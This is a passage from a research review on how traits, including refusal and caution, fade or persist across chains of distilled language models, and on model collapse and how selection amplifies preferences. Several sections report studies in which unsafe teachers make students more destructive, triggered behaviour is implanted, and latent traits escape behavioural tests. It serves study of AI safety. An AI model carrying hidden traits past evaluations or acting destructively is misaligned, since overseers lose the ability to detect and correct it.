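If each student keeps 90% of its teacher's trait (r = 0.9), 35% of the trait remains after ten links, 4% after thirty and less than 0.003% after one hundred. A skill with r = 0.99 would keep 90% of its strength over ten links. If ethical traits lost only slightly more per link than skills, a long chain would therefore end in models that were still competent but had lost most of the first teacher's restraint.

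The model rests on two assumptions that may be wrong: that each link loses the same share of the trait as the last, and that the trait declines towards zero. A new student usually already has some tendency to refuse harmful requests, so a chain of refusing models might instead decline towards the student's original level.

### A preference for owls over ten generations

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, measured how a trait declines along a chain. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 90 short answers about owls to make a teacher that named an owl whenever they asked it to choose an animal. As in the single-link experiments, the teacher then continued 30,000 number sequences, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on the completions that passed a numbers-only filter. That copy wrote the numbers for the next fresh copy, and so on for ten generations.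 Only the first teacher trained on text about owls. The researchers ran three of these chains, each with its own first teacher.

They tested the models in two ways. For behaviour, they asked each one 20 new questions about choosing an animal, three times each, and counted the answers that mentioned an owl. They also built a probe, which measures how far a model's internal state has moved from the original model's in the direction typical of the owl-loving teachers. If h(M) is the list of numbers that model M computes at a certain layer as it finishes reading a question, and v is a vector of length one in that direction, the value of the probe is

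π(M) = v · (h(M) − h(original)).

To avoid circularity, they calculated v for each chain from the teachers of the other two chains. The probe values below are from layer 24 of 28 and are given as fractions of the value for the chain's own teacher.

The teachers mentioned owls in every answer, the first students in 55.6% and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The original model never did so in 300 answers. The probe's score fell to about 0.75 at the first link and to 0.575 by generation ten. By both measures, the drop at the first link was larger than the total drop over the next nine. But the first link was also different in kind, because the teacher had learned from text about owls and its student learned only from numbers. A chain with the same kind of data throughout might not have such a large first drop.

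After that, the losses became smaller with each generation. A power law describes the decline in the probe closely:

πₖ ∝ k^(−0.11),

where k is the generation. Under this rule, each doubling of the chain's length costs about 7% of the remaining value, whether the chain grows from one generation to two or from fifty to one hundred. Vo and colleagues fitted the curve to generations one to seven and used it to predict the next three. It gave 0.589, 0.582 and 0.575, and they measured 0.587, 0.583 and 0.575. The match is very good, though the curve was nearly flat by then, so other slowly declining curves might have done about as well.

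The table compares the power law with two versions of the fixed-share model, one with r = 0.9 from the first teacher onwards and one with r = 0.97, the share that reproduces the probe's values at generations one and ten. Only the generation-ten row has a measurement, and the rows below it are extrapolations.

| Generation | Fixed share, r = 0.9 | Fixed share, r = 0.97 after the first link | Power law | Measured probe value |
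|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.575 | 0.575 | 0.575 |
| 30 (extrapolated) | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.51 | none |
| 100 (extrapolated) | 0.00003 | 0.04 | 0.45 | none |

The fixed share of 0.97 fits less well between its two end points, giving 0.66 at generation five, where the measured value was about 0.62. The evidence therefore favours a slowing decline, at least over ten generations. The two fitted curves differ by a factor of ten by generation one hundred, but no experiment has run for anywhere near that many generations.

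Vo and colleagues don't explain the slowdown. It may happen because the trait has several parts, some of which pass through number lists more easily than others. If half of a trait lost 40% per link and the other half lost 2%, 41% would remain after ten links, nearly all of it from the more durable half. The trait would then keep shrinking by about 2% per link. The power law would eventually stop fitting, and its figure for generation one hundred would be much too high.

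The behavioural results are too noisy to show the shape of the decline. Between generations one and ten, mentions of owls fell by about 10% per link on average, which matches r = 0.9. At that rate, practically none would remain by generation one hundred. But a curve that levels off at 23% fits the same ten points slightly better, so the data are compatible with the trait either disappearing or persisting.

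Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers behind these figures because a high share of their number completions passed the filter. They had trained eight teachers in the same way except for the random seed, and all eight mentioned owls in every answer. Yet their pass rates ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, because some teachers wrote words where they should have written numbers. The teacher with the lowest rate left only 444 examples, and its chain did not pass on the preference. When the researchers cut a successful teacher's data to 444 examples, its students' owl mentions fell from 36.7% to 3.9%, close to the original model's 2.5% on the same questions. The amount of data a teacher passes on can therefore determine whether a trait reaches even the first student.

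All the students trained with low-rank adapters, so the dispute over whether subliminal learning depends on such adapters applies to these chains too. The design also made the trait easier to pass on, because every student started as a copy of the same model.

### Chains of ordinary text

Number lists are unusual training data. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) instead ran chains on ordinary answers to people who wanted advice about work, health and personal dilemmas. They gave the first model one of seven traits, including superstitious optimism, sycophancy, contempt for humanity and "bliss", a gushing mystical tone. Each later generation was again a fresh copy of the starting model, trained on its predecessor's answers. Another model scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100.

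With 250 or 1,000 answers per generation, bliss stayed roughly constant, and in some chains it lasted for at least 20 generations. That would mean each generation retained a fixed share of the trait, close to one. With only a few dozen answers, the results were erratic. In one setting, superstitious optimism grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples, but fell almost to zero within six generations when the first model had trained on 26. Growth was rare overall. Roe and colleagues counted 12 cases in 270 runs that used free-form documents instead of answers.

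Bliss may have lasted better than the owl preference because it showed openly in the answers. A thousand mystical replies give a student far more to learn from than slightly unusual numbers do. This matters for ethical traits because some show in nearly every answer and others only when someone makes a dangerous request.

The weights each generation starts from also matter. Roe and colleagues ran other chains with direct preference optimisation, training each generation to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's. Traits regularly grew stronger when each generation continued from its predecessor's weights, but this growth mostly disappeared when each generation restarted from the original model.

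### Traits that are present but not expressed

In the owl chains, the probe kept 57.5% of its value over ten generations, while owl mentions fell to 21.1%. The gap became much wider when Vo and colleagues changed the system prompt from Qwen's standard one, which all their students had trained with. Without the standard prompt, the three generation-ten students never mentioned an owl in 180 answers, but the probe was still positive on every question, at about 30% of its value with that prompt. The first teachers still named owls in at least 75% of their answers without it, so the questions could bring out the preference.

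A positive probe value doesn't prove much by itself. The generation-ten students also scored positively on a decoy direction that the researchers built from two sets of questions about dolphins. Even the chain that failed to pass on the preference kept 15% to 18% of its teacher's probe value. So if the power law held until generation one hundred, the resulting value of 0.45 would not mean that the model's preference for owls was 45% as strong as its first teacher's.

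In a more direct test, the researchers took the difference between a generation-ten student's internal state and the original model's, then added it to the original model's state while that model wrote its answers. Without a system prompt, the original model then mentioned owls in 18.9% of answers, though the students mentioned none in that setting. The intervention was drastic, since the change was nearly as large as the state it was added to, but changes of the same size from two control chains produced no mentions of owls. The students' weights evidently still held the preference, but it did not show in their answers without the familiar prompt.

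The way models choose words partly explains this. If training raises the probability of "owl" from almost nothing to 3%, the model still nearly always names another animal. The evaluation also sampled only from the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of 80%, so a word with a probability of a few per cent could be excluded. A developer who can read the token probabilities might detect a weakened trait that a count of answers would miss.

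A clean result on a behavioural test therefore applies mainly to the conditions of the test. Developers should at least repeat the test with the system prompt used in training, because the owl preference remained visible under that prompt. They should also be cautious about small samples, because a student that mentioned no owl on any of the 20 questions could still, within statistical uncertainty, mention owls on up to 16% of similar questions.

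A developer might also check for a trait by taking the internal difference between the student and the original model and adding it to the original. This requires the student and the original model but not the teacher, which the developer may never have seen. However, Vo and colleagues knew to look for owls, and someone who didn't know the trait might not recognise it. Nobody has tested whether a model that shows no sign of a trait can still pass it on. Every student in these chains wrote its numbers with the standard prompt, under which the trait was still visible.

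### A theory of repeated distillation

Two papers from one group of physicists try to predict what happens to safety over many generations: Du, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation*, and Yi, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Reliability-Safety Bounds and Finite-Alignment Dynamics in AI Knowledge Distillation*. They reduce a model to two probabilities. Reliability, R, is the probability that it answers an ordinary request, and safety, S, is the probability that it refuses a hazardous one. With logit(u) = ln(u/(1 − u)), they define

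K = logit(R) + logit(S) and B = logit(R) − logit(S).

K measures how well the model distinguishes hazardous requests from ordinary ones, and B measures its general tendency to answer. A model that answers 90% of ordinary requests and refuses 80% of hazardous ones has K = 3.58. If its developer raises B without changing K, so that the model answers 98% of ordinary requests, it will refuse only 42% of hazardous ones.

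In the theory, distillation pulls the student's response towards the teacher's with a strength γ. Yi and colleagues first consider chains in which every student starts from the same original model, as in the owl experiment. Their recursion uses hyperbolic functions, but for safety it simplifies to

Sₙ = pSₙ₋₁ + q(1 − Sₙ₋₁).

Here p is the probability that a student refuses a hazardous request that its teacher refused, and q is the probability that it refuses one that its teacher answered. Both depend on s, the student's refusal rate before distillation: logit(p) = logit(s) + 2γ and logit(q) = logit(s) − 2γ.

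Suppose that new students refuse 60% of hazardous requests and that γ is about 0.9. Then p is 0.9, q is 0.2, and Sₙ = 0.2 + 0.7Sₙ₋₁. A first teacher that refuses 95% has a student that refuses 86.5%, whose own student refuses 80.6%. A first teacher that refuses only 5% has a student that refuses 23.5%. After ten generations the two chains stand at 67% and 65%, and both approach 66.7%. This is the fixed point, the value that the recursion leaves unchanged:

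S* = q/(1 − p + q).

Whether the first teacher was safe or reckless, the chain has erased its influence, and the original student model determines where the chain ends up. Stronger alignment slows this change and moves the refusal rate at which the chain settles further from 50%. If new students refuse more than half of hazardous requests, the chain ends somewhat safer than they began. Students that start at a 60% refusal rate can reach at most 69%, while a chain whose students start at 40% settles between 31% and 40%. According to this theory, a developer who restarts each generation from the same model should worry less about the first teacher than about that model.

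This recursion is a version of the fixed-share model. The distance to the fixed point shrinks by the same factor at every link, 0.7 in the example, so it does not follow a power law. If the recursion also governed mentions of owls in the owl experiment, they would have to fall at least as low as the original model's rate, which was almost certainly below 1.3%. A lasting floor near 23% would therefore contradict the recursion.

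Yi and colleagues then consider chains of ever smaller models. Each student starts with its teacher's values of K and B, reduced by a share α because a smaller model has less capacity, and distillation restores some of the loss. Safety survives only if α is below a critical value,

α_c = tanh(γ)/(1 + tanh(γ)).

At γ = 0.9, the critical loss per student is 42%. If each student loses more than that, the chain ends in models that answer half of all requests, whether ordinary or hazardous. The critical loss is never above 50%, whatever the value of γ.

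Below the critical loss, the final refusal rate again depends on the first teacher. If the first teacher refuses more than half of hazardous requests, the chain settles at a high refusal rate, and if it refuses fewer than half, at a correspondingly low one. With γ = 0.9 and a loss of 40% per generation, the equations give about 90% or 10%. A chain that starts at 55% would therefore end near 90%, and one that starts at 45% would end near 10%, which should be easy to test.

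Du and colleagues' earlier version covers weak alignment. It also has students that lose a share of their teacher's discrimination, here called a, but each new student starts with the same general bias towards answering or refusing. From one generation to the next,

Kₙ₊₁ ≈ (1 − a)Kₙ + 4γ(Rₙ + Sₙ − 1).

If a teacher refuses hazardous and ordinary requests equally often, it has no discrimination to pass on, and the last term is zero. If the students' starting bias is neutral, K survives when γ is greater than a and otherwise disappears. A third outcome is possible when the bias alone is strong enough to make a student answer, or refuse, more than about 79% of all requests. For some values of a and γ, the chain then keeps K only if the first teacher discriminates well.

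No experiment has tested any of these recursions on a chain of real models. Both papers compare only the trade-off curve with data, which come from single models whose refusal threshold other researchers had varied. Du and colleagues read 12 points off a published graph for a version of Llama 3 and found that K stayed close to 3.47, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Yi and colleagues added 19 usable points from a chatbot that answers questions about informed consent, and there K ranged from 3.4 to 5.2. These results make the curve a reasonable approximation for one model at a time, but they provide no evidence about what a student learns.

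Yi and colleagues also prove an upper limit on K for any model, based on how strongly its internal states separate the two kinds of request. The proof is sound, but the limit becomes infinite if some internal state occurs with only one kind of request. In a large network, two different prompts will almost never produce exactly the same state, so the limit probably rules out very little in practice.

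### Whether ethical traits fade faster than others

Nothing in these models depends on whether a trait is good or bad, so a chain that passes on a fondness for owls could presumably pass on caution too. Over a single link, Tang and Yen's harm-avoiding teacher passed on some of its caution. *SafeSteer* (2026) tests a developer's method for transferring safety. Its teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless requests, but students built on four different models learned the teacher's safety features without this excessive refusal. Transfer can also weaken other abilities. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports a 25.3% safety gain for a DeepSeek model trained on Qwen's data, but the model's reasoning became worse.

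Some results do suggest that models lose their ethical properties first. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks made students from several model families better at those tasks and more likely to comply with harmful requests. But the weakened refusals came from the students' own earlier safety training, and harmless tasks give a model no practice in refusing. The finding shows that distillation can damage a student's existing restraint, which is different from a teacher failing to pass on its own.

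Training on a teacher's refusals doesn't always make students safer. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), the teacher was OpenAI's o1-mini, and attempts to trick it into harmful answers succeeded only 3.1% of the time. Its students still became less safe, but their reasoning also declined, so this is poor evidence that ethical traits are especially fragile.

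Ethical properties don't all change by the same amount, and a single average for "ethics" would hide the differences. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models distilled from a reasoning teacher with ordinary instruction-tuned ones. The distilled models produced toxic output only slightly more often on harmless prompts (20.3% against 17.7%), but stereotyping rose from 4.9% to 10.5%, and accuracy on moral judgements fell from 59.1% to 52.5%.

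Whether a trait is passed on may depend more on how often it appears in the training data than on whether it is ethical. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), students picked up broad properties of their teachers, including behaviour related to particular benchmarks, even from number lists. The researchers also trained some teachers to refuse whenever a hidden trigger appeared. These teachers did so almost perfectly, but students trained on their text learned little of this behaviour, while students trained on their token probabilities learned considerably more. Refusing dangerous requests resembles this triggered behaviour because it appears only when a request is dangerous, whereas a general tendency to weigh risks can influence every answer.

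*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) fits this explanation. An unsafe teacher made its students more destructive by default when their instructions were ambiguous, but they mostly kept the narrower rule of obeying explicit prohibitions. Their general ability hardly changed, as they scored 65.7% on the knowledge test MMLU, compared with 68.4% for the baseline.

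Bad behaviour might still pass from teacher to student more easily than good behaviour. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that students copy their teachers' errors disproportionately, and that this effect grows as training relies more on the teacher. This may be partly because a competent student would have given most of the correct answers anyway, so the teacher's influence is easiest to see in its mistakes. The same could apply to ethics if students already have good safety training.

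*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) argues that researchers usually report how much of the teacher's main score a student keeps and seldom measure anything else. The known losses it surveys include telling which requests to answer and which to refuse, but also knowing when the model is uncertain, citing the right evidence and handling unusual cases. Ethical traits may seem particularly fragile partly because safety researchers look for their loss.

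The chain experiments do not show whether ethical traits decline faster than other traits. In Roe and colleagues' chains, sycophancy and contempt for humanity mostly persisted or declined, much as superstitious optimism did, but none of the seven traits was a virtue such as caution or honesty. A fair comparison would give one teacher an ethical trait, such as avoiding harm, and an equally strong but unrelated habit, such as preferring short sentences. Both would need to appear equally often in the training data, and the chain would need to run for at least ten generations. If harm avoidance still declined faster, ethical traits would be inherently fragile. If the two declined together, developers could protect ethical traits like any others, by making sure that every generation's data gives the student enough chances to learn them.

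## How repeated training on generated data loses rare content and amplifies preferences

When one model generates the training data for the next, the data will lack some content by chance, and some because a filter removed it or the model rarely writes it. Model collapse, the gradual loss of accuracy and diversity, begins with these gaps. Two small calculations show how the gaps grow.

### Losing variety by chance

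Suppose a model describes adult heights with a normal distribution (a bell curve) that has a mean of 170 cm and a variance of 100 cm², or a standard deviation of 10 cm. It generates 100 heights. A second model fits a normal distribution to those heights by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make them most probable. It then generates 100 heights for a third model, and so on.

The maximum-likelihood variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. Since a sample always lies a little closer to its own mean than to the true one, this estimate is on average too small, by a factor of 1 − 1/n for n samples. After k generations the expected variance is therefore

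E[σₖ²] = (1 − 1/n)ᵏ σ₀².

With 100 samples per generation, 37% of the original variance (0.99¹⁰⁰) remains after 100 generations. The other 63% becomes error in the mean, because each fitted mean differs slightly from the previous one and the differences accumulate. In the last model, heights vary by about 6 cm instead of 10, around an average that is typically about 8 cm off.

The expected variance is also higher than the variance of a typical chain. A few chains keep a large variance and raise the average, while the median chain keeps only about 13% of its original variance. Statisticians usually correct the estimate by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. The expected variance then never falls, but the median variance still drops to about 36% of the original after 100 generations. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) prove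 that even with this correction, the variance shrinks to zero with probability one, while the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit.

The other calculation concerns rare items, such as an unusual word or a minority opinion. If an item has a probability of 0.001, the chance that it is missing from 1,000 samples is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, again about 37%. A model that sets each item's probability to its frequency in the sample will then give the missing item a probability of zero, and no later generation can produce it. The item's expected share is still 0.001, because it might instead appear several times. If it appears three times, its share triples, but it can still disappear in a later generation.

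Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how long an item from the original data lasts. If it occurred once, its chance of surviving is 63% after one generation, and their formula gives about 16% after ten and 2% after a hundred. An item that occurred 100 times has at least an 86% chance of surviving a hundred generations.

If the process runs long enough, a single item replaces all the others, an outcome that *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls total collapse. The chance that a particular item is the one left equals its original share. An opinion expressed in 10% of the original texts therefore has a 90% chance of disappearing and a 10% chance of becoming the only opinion left.

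Losses due to chance are slow when samples are large. With 10,000 heights per generation, it would take 10,000 generations to lose the same 63% of the variance. If a million training examples included 1,000 refusals of harmful requests, chance alone would almost certainly not eliminate them within a hundred generations. Suresh and colleagues conclude that models close to ideal would take a very long time to forget anything fairly common. Real models degrade much faster than that, so chance can't be the only cause.

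### The founding experiments

Shumailov and colleagues first reported model collapse in a 2023 preprint. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The fine-tuned model then read every 64-token passage of the training text and wrote the next 64 tokens, which produced an artificial dataset of the same size for training the next generation. They continued to generation nine and repeated the experiment five times.

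A model's perplexity is lower the better it predicts a given text. On real Wikipedia text, perplexity was 115 before fine-tuning and 34 afterwards. Training on generated text alone raised it by 20 to 28 points. When each generation of models also trained on a random 10% of the original data, it rose only slightly. However, those models trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original text may not account for the whole difference.

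In one example, the prompt was a passage about medieval church architecture. The first model wrote more about architecture, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Collapse involves both lost variety and new errors. More of the later models' output was text to which the original model assigned a high probability, but the later models also wrote sequences that the original would almost never have produced.

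The method used to generate text probably sped this up. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing words at random. *FORTIFAI* (Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) points out that such methods over-represent common content even when the model has learned the data perfectly. Rare content then disappears because of the procedure, however large the dataset.

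The other founding study, *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* by Sina Alemohammad and colleagues, also appeared in 2023 and dealt mainly with images. They compared training loops with no real images, a fixed set of real images, and fresh real images in every generation. They concluded that quality or diversity declines unless each generation receives enough fresh real data. Shabgahi and colleagues also credit them with proving that in a fully synthetic loop, sampling bias (favouring typical outputs over unusual ones) shrinks the spread of the data by a constant factor per generation. At a factor of 0.9, only 12% of the spread is left after twenty generations, and larger samples don't prevent the loss.

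### Adding generated data to real data

Most of these early loops replaced each generation's training data with new output. On the web, however, old human text usually remains available alongside generated text. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, therefore compared two approaches: replacing the old data and keeping them while adding new output.

Researchers trained small language models with 9 to 125 million weights from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then generated a new collection of the same size to train the next one. When the new collection replaced the previous one, each successive model predicted real test stories worse. When the new collection was added to all the earlier data, including the original stories, predictions stayed as good or improved. When the dataset grew but contained only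 generated stories, predictions still got worse, though more slowly, so the benefit did not come from the amount of data alone.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in this experiment, so the result shows that keeping a fixed original source helps whether or not people wrote it. If that source contains an error or a prejudice, accumulation preserves it too.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also explain the difference mathematically, for linear regression. A first model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy real data, generates new noisy data from its fit, and passes them on. Let E₁ be the first model's expected squared error. If each dataset replaces the last, every generation adds the same amount of error, and after n generations

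E(replace) = n · E₁.

If the data accumulate, the newest dataset in generation i makes up only 1/i of the total. Its noise shifts the fit by 1/i as much, and the squared error it adds shrinks by 1/i². The total is

E(accumulate) = (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) · E₁,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times E₁. The table shows the error as a multiple of E₁. Its middle column follows their analysis of datasets that grow at the same rate but contain only the latest model's output.

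| Generation | Replace, constant size | Replace, growing size | Accumulate with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

Diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, behaved similarly when they produced the shapes of drug molecules: their error stayed roughly constant over eight generations when data accumulated. But an older type of image model, trained on photographs of faces, still got worse, though much more slowly. It still produced faces of both sexes but apparently stopped generating glasses and other accessories. A model can therefore lose uncommon features even when its average error is bounded, and many ethically important cases are uncommon.

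### How much real data a loop needs

Researchers disagree about whether mixing in real data solves the problem, partly because they define "collapse" differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define it as error that grows without limit, and by that definition accumulation prevents it. But after 100 generations the accumulated dataset is 100 times its original size, and the same quantity of real data would have cut the error to about a hundredth of E₁. The accumulated model's error is about 160 times as large. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) similarly notes that accumulation can produce a worse model than training on real data alone.

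Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues have argued that as little as 1% generated data can cause collapse, and that larger models and datasets don't reliably prevent it. This is less alarming than it sounds, because although more data eventually stops helping, nothing gets worse from one generation to the next. For example, if 1% of the heights in a dataset come from a model whose average is 10 cm too high, the estimated average stays 0.1 cm too high no matter how many more heights a developer collects in the same proportion.

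Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe collapse as generally irreversible and possible even when only a small share of the data is generated. An item that has disappeared from a closed loop is indeed lost for good, but fresh human data can bring it back. If 100 of every 1,000 samples are fresh, an item with a probability of 0.001 has a 9.5% chance of reappearing in each generation, so it would return after about ten generations on average and still be absent much of the time.

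The share of fresh data therefore matters a great deal, and Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, calculated its effect. In their loop, a share α of each generation's data is fresh and the current model generates the rest. An error from m generations ago then counts only

(1 − α)²ᵐ

as much as a new one. If every generation makes an equally large new error, the total settles at 1/(1 − (1 − α)²) times that error. This comes to 5.3 times for 10% fresh data, 1.3 times for 50% and 1.01 times for 90%.

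Their simulations over twenty generations fit this pattern. With 10% fresh data, the generated points gradually scattered away from the original clusters. With 50%, the clusters blurred somewhat but survived, and with 90% they remained stable. The theory holds only when each generation's own error is small, and only up to constant factors, so it does not give a minimum share of fresh data that is safe for every model. But it suggests that raising the share from 10% to 50% helps far more than raising it from 50% to 90%.

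The human share of training data can shrink even when plenty of new human text is added. Shabgahi and colleagues simulated this by having each model rewrite the whole previous dataset and then adding one new batch of human text. Over six stages, the human share fell from 100% to about a sixth. They did not reliably see collapse with fewer stages. Their remedy was to exclude from the training loss any token that the model already predicts with high confidence, since models are especially confident about their own text. They report that this let models tolerate more than 2.3 times as much generated data. The method uses no new outside information, so it can delay the loss of rare content but cannot restore lost content.

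Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) agree with some critics that variance is lost too slowly to matter in practice, but in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* they describe a faster kind of damage. They trained image models on 32,768 small photographs and then only on generated images. The early models produced new pictures, but within several generations the models could only copy their training images. The generated images had concentrated into many tight clusters, although the overall spread of the data changed little. The distance between neighbouring images predicted copying well, while variance predicted it poorly, so a developer who monitors only the overall spread of outputs could miss the problem.

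### Networks of models

A model trained on web data learns from the output of many other models as well as its own. Wu and colleagues proved that collapse depends on how the models are connected, which leads to some surprising predictions about such networks.

In the earlier mushroom example, system A teaches B, B teaches C and C teaches A. If a mycologist supplies specimens to A alone, none of the three collapses, because her information reaches B and C through A. But if B also learns from a fourth system that trains only on its own output, all three collapse despite her specimens, because the fourth system's errors pass through B to C and A.

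Wu and colleagues give an example in which adding a single connection between models causes collapse. A model that no longer updates teaches four others, one of which also receives real data. None of the five collapses. Then the first model begins to learn from one of its students. These two now learn only from each other, so they have no stable source, and the other three learn from them. All five collapse, including the one that receives real data.

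Checking its own data supply is not enough for a developer, because the damage may come from a supplier's supplier. But the theorem describes what happens after unlimited rounds. Suppose a model takes 99% of its data from people and 1% from a neighbouring model in a closed loop. In linear regression, the neighbour's errors shift the model's fit by a hundredth as much as they shift the neighbour's own, which adds a ten-thousandth of the neighbour's squared error to the model's. If the neighbour's squared error grows by one unit per round, a hundred rounds add only 0.01 units to the model's. Wu and colleagues would rightly classify the model as collapsing, but people might not notice for thousands of rounds.

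Learning from one another can also help models. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work by Vu and colleagues on networks in which every model learns from all the others. Interaction could improve these models' performance because their random errors partly cancelled out, but it also made the models more alike. Shared errors do not cancel out, and similar models are less likely to reveal them by disagreeing.

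### How selection shifts a model's behaviour

The calculations so far treat all outputs equally. In practice, people publish the answers they like, and developers filter generated data before training on it. Even a mild preference has a large effect when it is repeated in every round of training.

Suppose a model answers risky questions cautiously 90% of the time, so the odds of a cautious answer are 9 to 1. If selection multiplies those odds by a factor s in each round, then after t rounds

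odds(t) = sᵗ · odds(0).

With s = 0.9, twenty rounds reduce the odds to 9 · 0.9²⁰, or about 1.09 to 1, so the share of cautious answers falls from 90% to 52%. Another twenty rounds bring it down to 12%. With s = 1.1, the share rises from 90% to over 98% after twenty rounds.

A slight preference for direct answers is enough to produce such a factor, even if no user wants a reckless system. Suppose that users see two answers from the model and keep one, and the next model trains on the answers they kept. If users choose the bold answer 55% of the time when the other is cautious, each round multiplies the odds of caution by about 0.91, and the cautious share falls to 56% after twenty rounds.

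Larger samples reduce the losses caused by chance, but not the effect of selection by a consistent preference. In a dataset with millions of examples, a habit of refusing is much more likely to disappear because users find refusals annoying than because of random sampling.

Damien Ferbach and colleagues worked out the general theory in 2024. In their model, people choose among several outputs according to a reward, a number for how much they like each one, and the next generation of the model trains on the chosen outputs. Without real data, the average reward rises each round, and the model ends up producing only outputs with the highest reward. Curated retraining can therefore have the same effect as preference training without anyone intending it, and whether that is good depends on what people reward.

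Real data can halt the shift if they contain the behaviour that selection removes. In the earlier loop with s = 0.9, if human answers make up a fixed 10% of each round's data and 90% of them are cautious, the cautious share settles at about 70%. If half the data are human, it settles at about 89%. A modest amount of human data therefore prevents the complete loss of caution but does not preserve its original level. The calculation assumes that nobody applies the same preference to the human answers, which is optimistic if the human and generated answers come from the same website.

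### The "Anti-Ouroboros" experiment

Adapala (2025) claims in *The Anti-Ouroboros Effect* that selection can reverse collapse. Gemma 2B, a small Google model, summarised scientific articles over five generations, each trained on summaries by the one before. One version trained on all 100 summaries per generation, another on those that passed a quality filter, and a third on a random sample the same size as the filtered set. Adapala ran each version three times.

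On ROUGE-L, which compares a summary's wording with a reference text, the unfiltered version's score fell by 3.5% and the randomly filtered version's by 4.2%. Adapala reports a 6.6% improvement for the quality-filtered version, but measures it from a low of 0.1638 after the first round of filtering. By generation five, that version scored 0.1746, the same as the original model, so by this measure selection prevented a loss but produced no gain. Its scores on two other automatic measures rose by 0.35% and 2.29%. In a blind comparison, two human raters gave the quality-filtered model's summaries 4.5 out of 5 for factual accuracy and the unfiltered model's 3.8.

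Adapala also writes that the filter had a small probability of accepting a summary below the threshold, equal to one minus the recent average score. But with scores around 0.17, that probability would be above 80%, and the filter would have let most bad summaries through. Either the formula in the paper is wrong or the filter did much less than the results imply.

Assuming the filter worked, the loop was probably not closed. ROUGE-L needs a reference summary, normally the article's human-written abstract. Choosing summaries that resemble those abstracts brings human information into the loop, even if the model never trains on the abstracts. A simpler experiment in the same paper shows how much such information can help. The accuracy of a handwritten-digit classifier trained repeatedly on its own labels fell from 90% to 57% in ten rounds, while a version that looked up known correct labels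 stayed at about 95%.

None of this work tested ethical behaviour. A filter for good summaries would not help preserve refusals, and Adapala warns that a filter based on narrow values could amplify bias and make preferences uniform. Shi and colleagues chose training images for variety instead of quality, which slowed the shift towards copying. A similar method might protect rare viewpoints, but it would also protect rare mistakes.

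### Growing bias between groups and political slant

Shumailov and colleagues note that low-probability events often concern marginalised groups, so a model that loses information about these events will serve those groups worse. In the University of Toronto's *Training AI on machine-generated text could lead to ‘model collapse,’ researchers warn*, their co-author Nicolas Papernot predicted in 2023 that stronger bias against such groups might be an early symptom of collapse. A model could therefore become less fair well before its text turned into nonsense.

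The way a model chooses its words can produce such bias without any selection by people. Developers often generate text at a temperature below 1, a setting that makes probable words more probable still. At temperature τ, the odds between two options become

odds(new) = odds(old)^(1/τ).

Suppose a model gives "she" a 70% probability and "he" 30% when referring to a nurse. At a temperature of 0.8, it writes "she" 74% of the time. If each new model learns the proportion in the previous model's text and writes at the same temperature, the share of "she" reaches 93% after five generations. Over the same five generations, an option that starts at 1% falls below one in a million. Whichever option is more common at the start gains share in every generation, until the models use it almost every time.

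Refusals would follow the same rule. If a model refuses 90% of the harmful requests in its data, five generations at a temperature of 0.8 would raise the rate to 99.9%, while a starting rate of 40% would fall to about 23%. Real answers consist of many words, so no model will follow these figures exactly, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that error grew faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0. In 2023 Rohan Taori and Tatsunori Hashimoto had already linked the growth of bias in such loops to whether a model's outputs behave like random samples from its training data. A model adds little bias if it reproduces the proportions it learned, but a lot if it always gives the most likely answer.

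Researchers have measured fairness over many generations much less often than perplexity. In *Fairness Feedback Loops* (2024), Sierra Wyllie, Ilia Shumailov and Papernot followed image classifiers and generators through repeated training and found that accuracy, fairness between groups and the representation of minorities could all deteriorate, even when the original dataset was balanced. In the nurse example, the imbalance existed from the start, but a model can also introduce one if it learns one group's features less accurately than another's. The next generation then learns that imbalance as if it reflected the world.

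The main evidence on political slant comes from a 2024 study in which Ze Wang and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned GPT-2 on its own continuations of news articles. Its continuations leaned further to the right over the generations. They argue that bias can grow this way without model collapse, which is plausible because selection and a low temperature can both amplify a preference while the model stays fluent. The direction probably depends on the model and the articles, so the result is no reason to expect other systems to drift to the right. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and had no modern safety training, and neither group of researchers measured refusals or harm avoidance. The most relevant experiment for ethical limits would train a current model over ten or more generations, vary the temperature and the share of human data, and measure both compliance rate and perplexity.

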